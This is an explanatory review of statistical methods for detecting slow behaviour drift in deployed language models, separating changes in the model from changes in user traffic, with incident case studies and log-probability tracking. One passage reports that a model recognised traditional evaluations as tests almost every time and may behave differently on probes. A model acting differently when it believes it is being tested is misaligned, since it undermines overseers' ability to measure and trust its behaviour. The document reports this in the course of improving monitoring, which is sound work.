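# Detecting gradual behaviour drift in deployed language models when user traffic is also changing

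## What is watched in a deployed language model, and how

A deployed language model handles requests from real users, for example in a chat assistant, a coding tool or a company's help desk. Operators usually keep measuring the model after release. They may track the share of requests it refuses, the share of tasks it completes, or how often its answers break a content rule. A behaviour measure is a number like these, computed from the model's responses, and behaviour drift is a lasting change in that number. Drift can happen suddenly, but slow drift is harder to notice because each week looks much like the one before.

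Methods for detecting behaviour drift are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists detecting drift among the open difficulties, along with choosing a baseline and deciding what deviation from it should prompt action.

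### The deployed system

Users interact with a deployed system that includes more than the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions for every conversation, is first added to each request. The request then passes through a harness, the software that manages the model's prompts, context and tools. A router may choose which model or server will handle it, and serving software runs the weights on particular hardware. A change in any of these other parts can shift a behaviour measure even when the weights stay the same.

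A deployed model's behaviour can change because of faults or changes in the system around it. Anthropic traced complaints about a coding tool to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning and a line in the system prompt, and reported that its programming interface (API) was unaffected (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, April 2026). InfoQ (2025) reported an earlier episode caused by faults in infrastructure, routing and compilation on a service that runs across three hardware platforms. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, therefore argue for evaluating the whole deployment, including its rules for retrieval, memory and escalation, rather than the model alone.

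An outside customer sees little of this. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note that a change in a hosted model's behaviour could stem from new weights, a revised safety policy, a different serving system or ordinary randomness. Randomness matters even to an operator who can see everything, since the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. When Chishti and colleagues ran each of their 25 prompts three to five times, some prompts produced responses that passed every check in one run and failed in another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the measurement noise to the models' own variability and less to the AI scorer that graded the answers. Its evidence comes from two small open models, but it implies that asking more questions improves precision more than using a better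 grader does.

### Live traffic and fixed probes

An operator can measure a model's behaviour on live traffic by sampling real conversations and grading the responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For each category of misbehaviour, the researchers wrote a fixed grading prompt and had a language model apply it to the last response in each conversation. Many of the rates were very low. Harassment, for instance, appeared in 56.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and in 63.4 from GPT-5.4.

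Such a rate depends on the grader as well as the model. Freezing the grading prompt matters because changing graders partway through the year can shift the rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The rate also depends on which conversations are sampled. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attachments, among others, so "live traffic" here means only the part that the company's privacy rules and data pipeline allowed them to sample.

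The alternative is a fixed probe set, a collection of prompts that the operator sends to the system repeatedly. Because the prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the graded answers points to a change in the system (or, again, in the grader). Outsiders can use this method too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly queries to 189 commercial endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes. The queries tracked the probability that a model assigns to a single token, a fragment of text. This is a cheap and sensitive way to detect a change, but it does not show whether users would notice.

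As usage changes, a fixed set of probes can become a poor guide to how often users encounter a behaviour, even if it still detects changes in the system. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, had recent OpenAI models write new final responses, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The rates from the old prompts were within a factor of about three of the production rates on average. They were least accurate where usage had changed most from the original data, especially in work with tools and many steps.

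A model may also recognise a probe as a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, compared with 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for conversations OpenAI had rebuilt from real traffic. This is a good reason to draw probes from real requests where privacy allows.

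### One rate, two moving parts

Live traffic mixes many kinds of request. Call each category, such as coding or health questions, a slice, and call the shares of all requests that fall in each slice the traffic mix. The aggregate rate, the behaviour measure averaged over all traffic at time *t*, is then

R(t) = Σ w_k(t) b_k(t),

where the sum runs over the slices *k*, w_k(t) is the share of requests that fall in slice *k*, and b_k(t) is the behaviour measure within that slice. The shares add up to one. Either factor can move R.

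Take an invented assistant that receives only coding and health requests. It refuses 1% of the coding requests throughout.

| Situation | Health share of traffic | Refusals among health requests | Aggregate refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 25% | 9% | 3.0% |
| More health requests, same system | 31.25% | 9% | 3.5% |
| Same traffic, stricter system | 25% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Fewer health requests, stricter system | 20% | 11% | 3.0% |

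An operator who plots only the last column cannot tell the second row from the third. They would also miss that the system has become stricter in the fourth row, because the plot stays flat.

Williams and colleagues say usage changes because of new applications, world events, new tools, privacy updates and seasonal habits. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and its successor. The comparison doesn't show how much of this variation came from users, because the company was also updating system prompts and making other adjustments in the same months.

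Operators can monitor the two factors separately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, distinguishes drift in a system's inputs from drift in its predictions, and some tools cover only the inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes one that tracks the mix of queries in a service with hundreds of millions of users, using structured summaries in place of the private text. The b_k are harder to monitor because someone has to decide how to divide the traffic into slices. As *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges, grouping interactions into classes means treating all those in a class as equivalent. If health questions shift from diet to drug doses, b_k for the health slice can rise even though nobody has changed the system.

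### Testing whether a rate has changed

Suppose the assistant in the table refused 3.0% of requests during a reference period, the earlier data used for comparison. Each week the operator grades 10,000 randomly chosen responses. Even if nothing changes, the measured refusal rate will vary by chance from week to week. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or about 0.17 percentage points.

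A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that nothing of interest has happened. Here, the null hypothesis is that the refusal rate is still 3.0%. The operator picks a critical value and rejects the null hypothesis when the measured weekly rate exceeds it. With a critical value of 3.28%, chance alone leads to a rejection in about 5% of weeks when the underlying rate has not changed. This percentage is the false-alarm rate, also called the size of the test or its type I error rate.

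Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size and shape. If the true rate has risen to 3.5%, the weekly test detects the change about 88% of the time. If it has risen only to 3.1%, the test detects the change about 15% of the time, so a week without a detection is very weak evidence that the rate has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* sensibly accompanies a finding of no drift with a statement of how large a drift the test could have missed.

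These figures are correct only if the 3.0% is exact. If the reference period also contained only 10,000 graded responses, its sampling error would require a higher critical value, and the power to detect a rise to 3.5% would fall from 88% to about 66%. *A Distributional Framework* allows comparison with either the previous period or the first one, and the choice matters a great deal for slow drift. A refusal rate that rises by 0.05 percentage points a week barely differs from the previous week's, but after ten weeks it is half a point above where it started.

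The null hypothesis should also specify what is assumed to stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) writes it as θ₀ = θ₁, meaning that the model's parameters have not changed. An operator who tests the refusal rate has a different null hypothesis, that the rate has not changed. New weights may have no effect on the refusal rate, while a new system prompt may double it even if the weights stay the same.

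The critical value of 3.28% came from a textbook formula that assumes 10,000 independent yes-or-no outcomes. Real records don't fit this assumption well, since one user may send twenty similar requests and Sundays differ from Mondays. Some statistics also have no simple formula for a critical value. For example, an analyst might split a year's record at every possible date, compare the average refusal rate before and after each split, and keep the largest gap. The analyst would then need another way to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

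The bootstrap uses simulation to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. The analyst estimates the slow movement in the observed record, subtracts it, and uses the remaining noise to generate several thousand artificial records built to contain no change. Computing the largest gap in each artificial record gives the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis. The critical value is the value that only 5% of these gaps exceed. If the real record has a gap of 0.6 points and only 40 of 5,000 artificial records have one at least that large, chance is a poor explanation for it.

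The artificial noise has to resemble the real noise. Reshuffling single days would destroy the links between neighbouring ones, so *Gradual changes in functional time series* (2024) uses a version that works with blocks of consecutive observations. Other versions multiply the noise by random numbers. The noise may also grow or shrink over the year. *Nuisance Parameters Free Changepoint Detection in Non-stationary Series* (Pešta and Wendler, 2018) presents bootstrap tests for a change in the average that stay valid while the variance changes. The variance here is a nuisance feature, a property of the data that may change over time but is not what the test is about. The traffic mix is also a nuisance feature when the aim is to detect changes in the model. *Functional estimation and change detection for nonstationary time series* (2022) describes how a test that overlooks such a feature can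 signal a change in a quantity that stayed constant.

### Finished records and running streams

A retrospective test runs once, on a complete record. An operator could use one in December to check whether refusals drifted during the year. A sequential monitor runs while the data arrive. *Open-end nonparametric sequential change-point detection based on the retrospective CUSUM statistic* (2020) defines the purpose of such a monitor as issuing an alarm as soon as possible once the process behind the data seems to have changed.

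A retrospective test repeated every week is an unreliable monitor because false alarms accumulate. If each week's test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without change is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. *Monitoring procedure for parameter change in causal time series* (2012) credits Chu and colleagues with drawing attention to this problem. They proposed a procedure designed for repeated testing.

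Reducing false alarms lengthens the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. If the refusal rate climbs from 3.0% by 0.05 points a week, an alarm under the loose weekly rule becomes more likely than not by the fourth week. To hold the chance of a false alarm over the whole year to about 5%, the operator must raise the weekly critical value to about 3.53%, and an alarm then becomes more likely than not only around the eighth or ninth week. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates the same trade-off with a simulated series whose average jumps slightly after observation 500. One setting detected the jump 60 observations late, and a more sensitive one would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

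Researchers balance false alarms against detection delay in different ways, which makes their methods harder to compare. According to *A new approach for open-end sequential change point monitoring* (2019), most twentieth-century procedures minimised the delay and usually did not control the probability of a false alarm. *Adaptive Change Point Monitoring for High-Dimensional Data* (2021) explains that many of them instead control the average run length, which is the mean time to an alarm when nothing has changed. Researchers in a separate tradition start with a reference sample that is free of changes and report size (the false-alarm probability), power and average delay. *TWIN* (2025), which follows this tradition, notes that the amount of reference data limits how small a change many common procedures can detect.

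The choice of method also depends on whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually. An abrupt-break monitor is designed on the assumption that behaviour jumps from one stable level to another. A gradual-change test checks whether a quantity stayed constant, and it remains valid and has power when the change is slow. Gradual-change tests with bootstrap critical values can reasonably be expected to do better on slow drift in a language model, but there appears to be no published trial that runs both kinds of method side by side on live language-model traffic. Evidence on which does better therefore has to come from theory, simulations and documented incidents.

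The other question is whether an operator can tell a real change in the model from a shift in traffic, and what they would have to measure to do so. A test of R(t) can correctly detect that the aggregate refusal rate has risen from 3.0% to 3.5% without showing whether the model became stricter or more people began asking about their health. More data will make the rise more certain but won't explain it.

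## Sudden, gradual and staggered change

Three shapes of change cover most of what happens to a deployed system, and two of them can look identical in an aggregate rate.

### Step, slope and staggered change

Consider the underlying rate b_k(t) in a single slice, meaning the rate an operator would measure with an unlimited number of graded responses. The rate makes a step if it is constant at one level until some date τ and constant at another level from then on:

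b_k(t) = b_k for t < τ, and b_k(t) = b_k + δ_k for t ≥ τ.

The rate follows a slope if it changes without jumps. The simplest slope is a straight line, b_k(t) = b_k + s(t − τ) from date τ onwards, where s is the change per week.

A staggered change consists entirely of steps, but each slice has its own date τ_k. If the traffic mix stays fixed, the aggregate rate is

R(t) = R₀ + Σ w_k δ_k · 1[t ≥ τ_k],

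where R₀ is the starting rate and 1[t ≥ τ_k] equals one once the change has reached slice *k* and zero before that. Each date adds a jump of w_k δ_k. With many slices the jumps are small, and the aggregate appears to slide.

Suppose an assistant serves ten equally sized slices of traffic and refuses 3% of requests in each. Its refusal rate then rises to 4% in one of three ways.

| How the change arrives | Before | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
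|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: all slices jump in week 1 (aggregate) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Slope: every slice rises 0.1 points a week (aggregate) | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Staggered: one slice jumps each week (aggregate) | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Staggered: the slice that jumps in week 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Only the rates within slices can distinguish the slope from the staggered change, and those rates are noisy. An operator who grades 10,000 responses a week has 1,000 per slice, so each slice's weekly rate has a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points. The full one-point jump is less than two standard errors, and chance could produce a similar jump in any of the ten slices.

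An operator can slice requests by subject, such as coding or health, or by the app they came from, the length of the conversation or the server that answered them. The deployed system assigns requests to servers, so a change in the share each server answers is a change in the system, even if users keep asking for the same things.

Whether a change counts as sudden or gradual also depends on how often the operator measures. If a new version spreads to all users over six hours, the change appears as a slope on an hourly chart but as a step on a weekly one.

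### A routing fault that grew

In August 2025 users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that serves the models. The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the misdirected share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached the last platform on 18 September.

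If p(t) is the share of requests that go to the wrong servers, the aggregate rate is

R(t) = b_right + p(t) × (b_wrong − b_right).

Anthropic did not report how far b_wrong lay below b_right, so suppose the model completed 70% of tasks on the wrong servers and 80% on the right ones. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers would lower the aggregate by 0.08 points, far too little to notice in a sample of 10,000 responses, where the standard error is 0.4 points. Sending 16% there would lower it by 1.6 points, or four standard errors. But the share was 16% for only a single hour, and a weekly sample would average that hour with many in which the share was lower.

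Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the impact as increasing from 29 August to 4 September. Anthropic did not publish the hourly shares, so the increase could have been a steady climb or a jump followed by large daily swings. Either way, it resulted from two sudden events, the original fault and the load-balancing change.

The incident's apparent severity depended on where it was measured. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misdirected traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, while on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Bad responses therefore came in runs from the same users and were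 not independent.

The other two faults were sudden changes, each with its own start date. On 25 August a misconfiguration began putting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Around the same time, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated operations running nearby. Anthropic rolled the code back on Sonnet 4 even though it never managed to reproduce the fault there.

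Anthropic admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged response could still end in a correct answer. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations. Staff did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change. The status page still listed only two faults on 9 September, and the postmortem eight days later listed three.

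### Three changes to a coding tool

The Claude Code incident of spring 2026 is closer to textbook staggered change. Anthropic attributes the confusing pattern of complaints to three changes, each affecting a different slice of traffic on a different schedule.

| Change | Start | Reversal | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
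| Bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| System prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Two of the changes were active at once from 26 March to 7 April and, at least for users with the latest release, none was active from 10 to 16 April. The aggregate would therefore have fallen in two stages, recovered in two stages and dipped again. A test for a straight-line decline over the whole period could easily miss this pattern, because the recovery offsets much of the fall.

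Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. The company's internal tests had found that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. A message in the product announced the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default after users complained.

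The bug that cleared earlier reasoning began suddenly, but its effects built up gradually within a conversation. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an idle hour, to make resuming cheaper. The faulty code cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A plot of quality against the number of turns since the idle hour would show a gradual decline, while a plot against the date would show a sudden drop on 26 March.

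Internal testing missed this bug for several reasons. Anthropic's staff often used a different build from the public one, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning unintentionally hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which automated evaluations are unlikely to include. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed it, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

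The prompt line, which asked the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more, was released because the first set of evaluations was too narrow. Several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls this a 3% drop in quality, which is too general for a result on one evaluation. A drop of that size is also easy to miss, because the standard error of a single run is about 1.8 points on an evaluation with 500 tasks and a success rate near 80%.

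InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the tool had moved from researching first towards editing first and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms fit the three causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. Such a decline could come from gradual change or from overlapping steps. Anthropic's list of dates settles which it was here, but outsiders did not have that list until 23 April.

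### Codex and the growth of compaction

Public complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew after the company launched a new model for it on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its main product metrics. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) concludes that no single large fault explained a consistent decline. The team instead suspected a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of which new features had encouraged.

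In its search, OpenAI moved its employees to the same setup as outside users, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and linked user feedback to the hardware that produced each response. It fitted statistical models relating hourly user retention to the software version, time of day, server cluster and other features of a request. It also evaluated web search and two months of prompt changes, and ruled both out.

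Two of the faults OpenAI found are unlikely to explain much of the decline. A bug in the code that constrains which tokens the model may choose made it switch languages in the middle of an answer, but this affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Even if all of those sessions had failed as a result, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points. OpenAI also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse in evaluations. If that hardware had always been slightly worse, it could have caused a decline only by handling a growing share of requests, and OpenAI did not report whether it had.

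When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the window and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance worsened as the number of compactions in a session rose. Suppose Codex completes 80% of tasks in sessions without compaction and 70% in sessions with it. If the share of sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, the aggregate success rate falls from 79% to 77%, even though the rate in each group is unchanged.

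In practice, people with long, difficult tasks are more likely to need compaction, so some of the gap between the groups would exist without it. OpenAI did not publish the share of sessions that used compaction or the size of the loss, so we can't tell how many of the complaints compaction explains. It also reported that turns and tokens per session had held fairly steady over the previous several weeks. If so, longer conversations were probably not the main reason for the increase, at least in those weeks. Users may instead have adopted a new feature, or the tools they added may have taken up more of the context window.

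Codex users were connecting more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking a model to outside software. Based on its evaluations, OpenAI recommended simpler setups. Connecting more tools, like compaction, is a change in how people used the product that also alters what the model receives, so whether it counts as a change in traffic or in the model depends on how one defines the two.

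By the definitions above, both Anthropic incidents had sudden causes, and at most their aggregate effect was gradual. Codex is the only one of the three with a plausible gradual cause, since neither the spread of compaction nor the growth in tools has a single start date. Even there, the share of sessions in a worse-performing group was what changed slowly. Sorting requests by subject would have done little to reveal the sudden changes in Anthropic's incidents, because the faults depended on servers, settings and whether sessions had been idle. An operator would have had to record those details for every request before knowing that they mattered.

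### Drift with fixed weights

None of these incidents shows an otherwise unchanged system drifting continuously in its behaviour. A model's weights do not degrade with use, so there is no obvious reason to expect such drift, but a few long records make it possible to check.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, queried one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They used the same multiple-choice physics problem and settings each time, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, and a fitted line showed no significant trend (p = 0.303). If the answers were independent, a steady fall of about 0.03 over the three months would have given a significant result roughly 80% of the time. The study is therefore decent evidence that any drift was small,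 but it covers only one problem.

The same study reports daily and weekly cycles that account for about 20% of the variation and move the score by up to 0.14. A cycle of that size could mislead anyone monitoring drift, because a few days' measurements might cover only its falling half and look like a lasting decline. But the published numbers cast doubt on the cycles. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent scores would have a variance of about 0.0068 by chance alone. The reported strength of the cycles implies that the averages had a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves very little for cycles to explain. The study also found six significant peaks among the 88 frequencies examined, when pure noise would produce about four.

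Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that busy servers could cause such cycles, for instance if a provider sends requests to a compressed version of the model at peak times, but they did not test this. Anthropic denies ever lowering Claude's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Load could still have some unintended effect, because servers process requests in batches. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains that the other requests in a batch slightly alter the computed probabilities.

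That project also tracked the same dated version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change. This rules out a large jump, but the test was poorly suited to detecting gradual drift. It compared the average log probabilities of tokens in neighbouring windows of 24 hourly samples, and raised an alarm only if the difference was above 1.0 and also far outside the usual range. If all the log probabilities had drifted by 0.01 a day, they would have moved by about 1.8 over six months, but neighbouring windows would have differed by only about 0.01, which is too little to raise the alarm.

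More recent models have shorter records. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models about 100 short tests, daily for most models, from 17 to 31 August 2026. Scores fluctuated from day to day without a consistent trend in any model, but two weeks is too short to rule out slow drift. *GardenBench* suggests that the fluctuations may reflect models improving and degrading after release. However, each model attempted each test only once per run, so ordinary randomness could produce the same pattern. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell two days before OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. The model had reached its highest score so far the day before the fall, so a lower score was likely anyway.

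Continuous drift therefore remains undocumented in systems where every part stays fixed. When only the weights are fixed, other parts of the system can change gradually. For example, a model that searches the web or a company's files receives different text as those sources change, so its answers to the same question can change too. No published postmortem appears to trace a decline to this cause, whereas OpenAI's report does document the growth in connected tools.

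The share of requests routed to each model can also change gradually. Reddit users quoted by InfoQ complained that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. Nobody has shown that this share grew, but if it did, the tool's average performance could decline even though the models hadn't changed. The same could happen if a provider gradually moved traffic from one kind of hardware to another.

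Rollouts are the most predictable source of gradual change, because operators plan them. Anthropic already sent new code to a small "canary" group first, and after the spring incident it promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. If a new version refuses 4% of requests instead of 3% and reaches another tenth of users each week, the overall refusal rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. An outside customer who measures only the average sees a gradual rise, but the operator knows which users have each version and can compare the two groups on the same day, which removes most of the difficulty of separating a change in the model from a change in traffic.

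## Comparing a model with its earlier self on fixed prompts

An outside customer usually can't run a model's old and new versions side by side, but can compare its responses to a fixed set of prompts on two dates. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made this approach widely known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. As *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, these were openly different versions, so the study measured the effect of known updates and did not search for hidden ones.

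One task asked whether a number was prime, and at first Chen and colleagues used only prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that the number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not. On a list of primes, a model that always says yes scores 100% and one that always says no scores 0%, but both score 50% if only half the numbers are prime. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability. The drop in accuracy was poor evidence of a lost ability but good evidence of a change in behaviour, which could still break an application built around the earlier answers.

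Chen and colleagues also measured how often a version's answer changed when they repeated a prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan, gives their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. Any comparison between dates needs such a baseline. If 10% of answers differ between March and June, but 7% differ between two runs on the same day, most of the mismatch is randomness.

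Kirgis and colleagues used a similar design in 2026 on a product whose versions are less clearly labelled. By Kaplan's account, they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a single API model name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. With only two dates, the study can't show whether the behaviour changed suddenly or gradually, and Kaplan notes that it doesn't state the smallest change it could have measured.

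### Measuring the distance between two sets of responses

Let P be the distribution of a system's responses to the chosen prompts on the first date, and Q the distribution on the second. The null hypothesis is P = Q. The analyst has only samples from P and Q, so they need a statistic that stays near zero when P = Q and grows when the two differ.

A common choice compares distances across dates with distances within them:

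D = 2A − W₁ − W₂.

Here A is the average distance between a response from the first date and one from the second, W₁ is the average distance between two responses from the first date, and W₂ is the same average for the second date. If nothing has changed, all three averages are equal apart from sampling noise, and D is close to zero.

Two methods of this form differ mainly in how they measure the distance between responses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) counts the positions at which two responses have different tokens. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) first converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. If a system starts phrasing the same advice differently, the change should therefore show up more strongly in the token count than in the embeddings.

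Suppose the only possible responses are yes and no, and the distance between two responses is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the share of yes answers rises from 60% to 70%, then A = 0.46, W₁ = 0.48 and W₂ = 0.42, so D = 0.02. In this example D is always twice the square of the change in that share, so slow drift is harder to detect by comparing consecutive weeks. If the share rises by one percentage point a week for ten weeks, D is 0.02 when the analyst compares the last week with the start, but only 0.0002 when they compare it with the week before.

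### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and three colleagues, presents a much cheaper comparison. It uses the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely next tokens. They reveal small shifts in the model's token probabilities that a customer would need many ordinary responses to notice.

The prompt is the single letter "x", and the customer requests one token in return. The API also reports log probabilities for 5 to 20 tokens, depending on the provider. These values fluctuate even when the model is the same, because of batching and hardware differences, so the customer repeats the request N times on each date and averages each token's log probability. When a token is missing from one response's list, the customer substitutes the lowest value on that list, since the token's true value can't be higher.

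The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two dates:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens observed and ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are the average log probabilities of token *i* on the two dates. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on the first date and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.3 on the second, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and S is about 0.17.

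A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a value that large. The analyst pools all 2N responses, shuffles them into two groups of N, recomputes S, and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real data. If the distribution hasn't changed, grouping the responses by date is no more likely to give a large S than grouping them at random.

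Shuffling treats responses from different days as interchangeable. If servers were much busier on one date, the surrounding requests could shift the log probabilities without any change to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues accept this because they count new hardware and serving software as changes that a customer should know about. The possibility of such a shift gives someone who wants to know whether refusals have become more common another reason to investigate before drawing a conclusion.

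### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark named TinyChange from five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, making 58 altered versions of each. They trained some versions for a further 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step, on real conversations between users and GPT-4. For others, they added random noise to the weights or removed a fraction of them, from about one in a thousand to all of them. They then compared each original model with itself 1,000 times and each altered version with its original 1,000 times, using ten responses per prompt from each side.

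They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a real change gives a larger statistic than a randomly chosen one without. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two rival methods were Model Equality Testing and measuring accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark.

| Method | What it sends and receives | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
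|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One prompt, one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra | 100 questions, 5 tokens each | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens each | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt every hour. At that rate, a comparison with ten responses to each prompt on each side would use 20 hours of data. DailyBench, a tracking project that tested five models four times a day on a small benchmark, stopped after 40 days because it was costing $5 a day.

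The difference in AUC between log-probability tracking and the algebra questions is small, and their intervals overlap a good deal. The overall scores also depend on the benchmark's mix of trivial and drastic alterations. Log-probability tracking has a much clearer advantage on subtle alterations. It could detect the removal of about one weight in 1,024 with an AUC of 0.9, while the algebra questions needed the removal of one in 16 to reach that score, and Model Equality Testing needed the removal of half the weights.

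All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Chauvin and colleagues suggest this was because the changes were smaller. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary training.

TinyChange measures how well a method detects altered weights, including those altered by a single training step on one harmless conversation. A method that does well on it could still be useless for detecting changes in refusal rates or task success.

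### Slow drift in the live record

In live monitoring of 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues computed S between neighbouring windows of 24 hourly responses. They reported a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its mean over a running window of 100 samples.

Slow drift can go undetected by both parts of this rule. The windows are only a day apart, so the log probabilities would have to move by an average of 1.0 a day to reach the minimum. A fall of 1.0 divides a token's probability by about 2.7. A token's probability could therefore drop from 40% to 15% in one day and to about 5% the next without setting off the alarm, provided the average movement stayed below 1.0.

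The running window makes this worse. A steady drift raises every reading by about the same amount, so after roughly 100 hours the raised level becomes normal and the current reading no longer stands out, however far the model has moved from where it began. A rollout in many small stages could go undetected in the same way.

The obvious remedy is to keep the first day's responses as a permanent reference. A drift of 0.01 a day would then produce a difference of only 0.3 after a month, so the analyst would need a threshold lower than 1.0 and a long stable record from which to estimate it. Chauvin and colleagues also suggest using control charts that add up small deviations.

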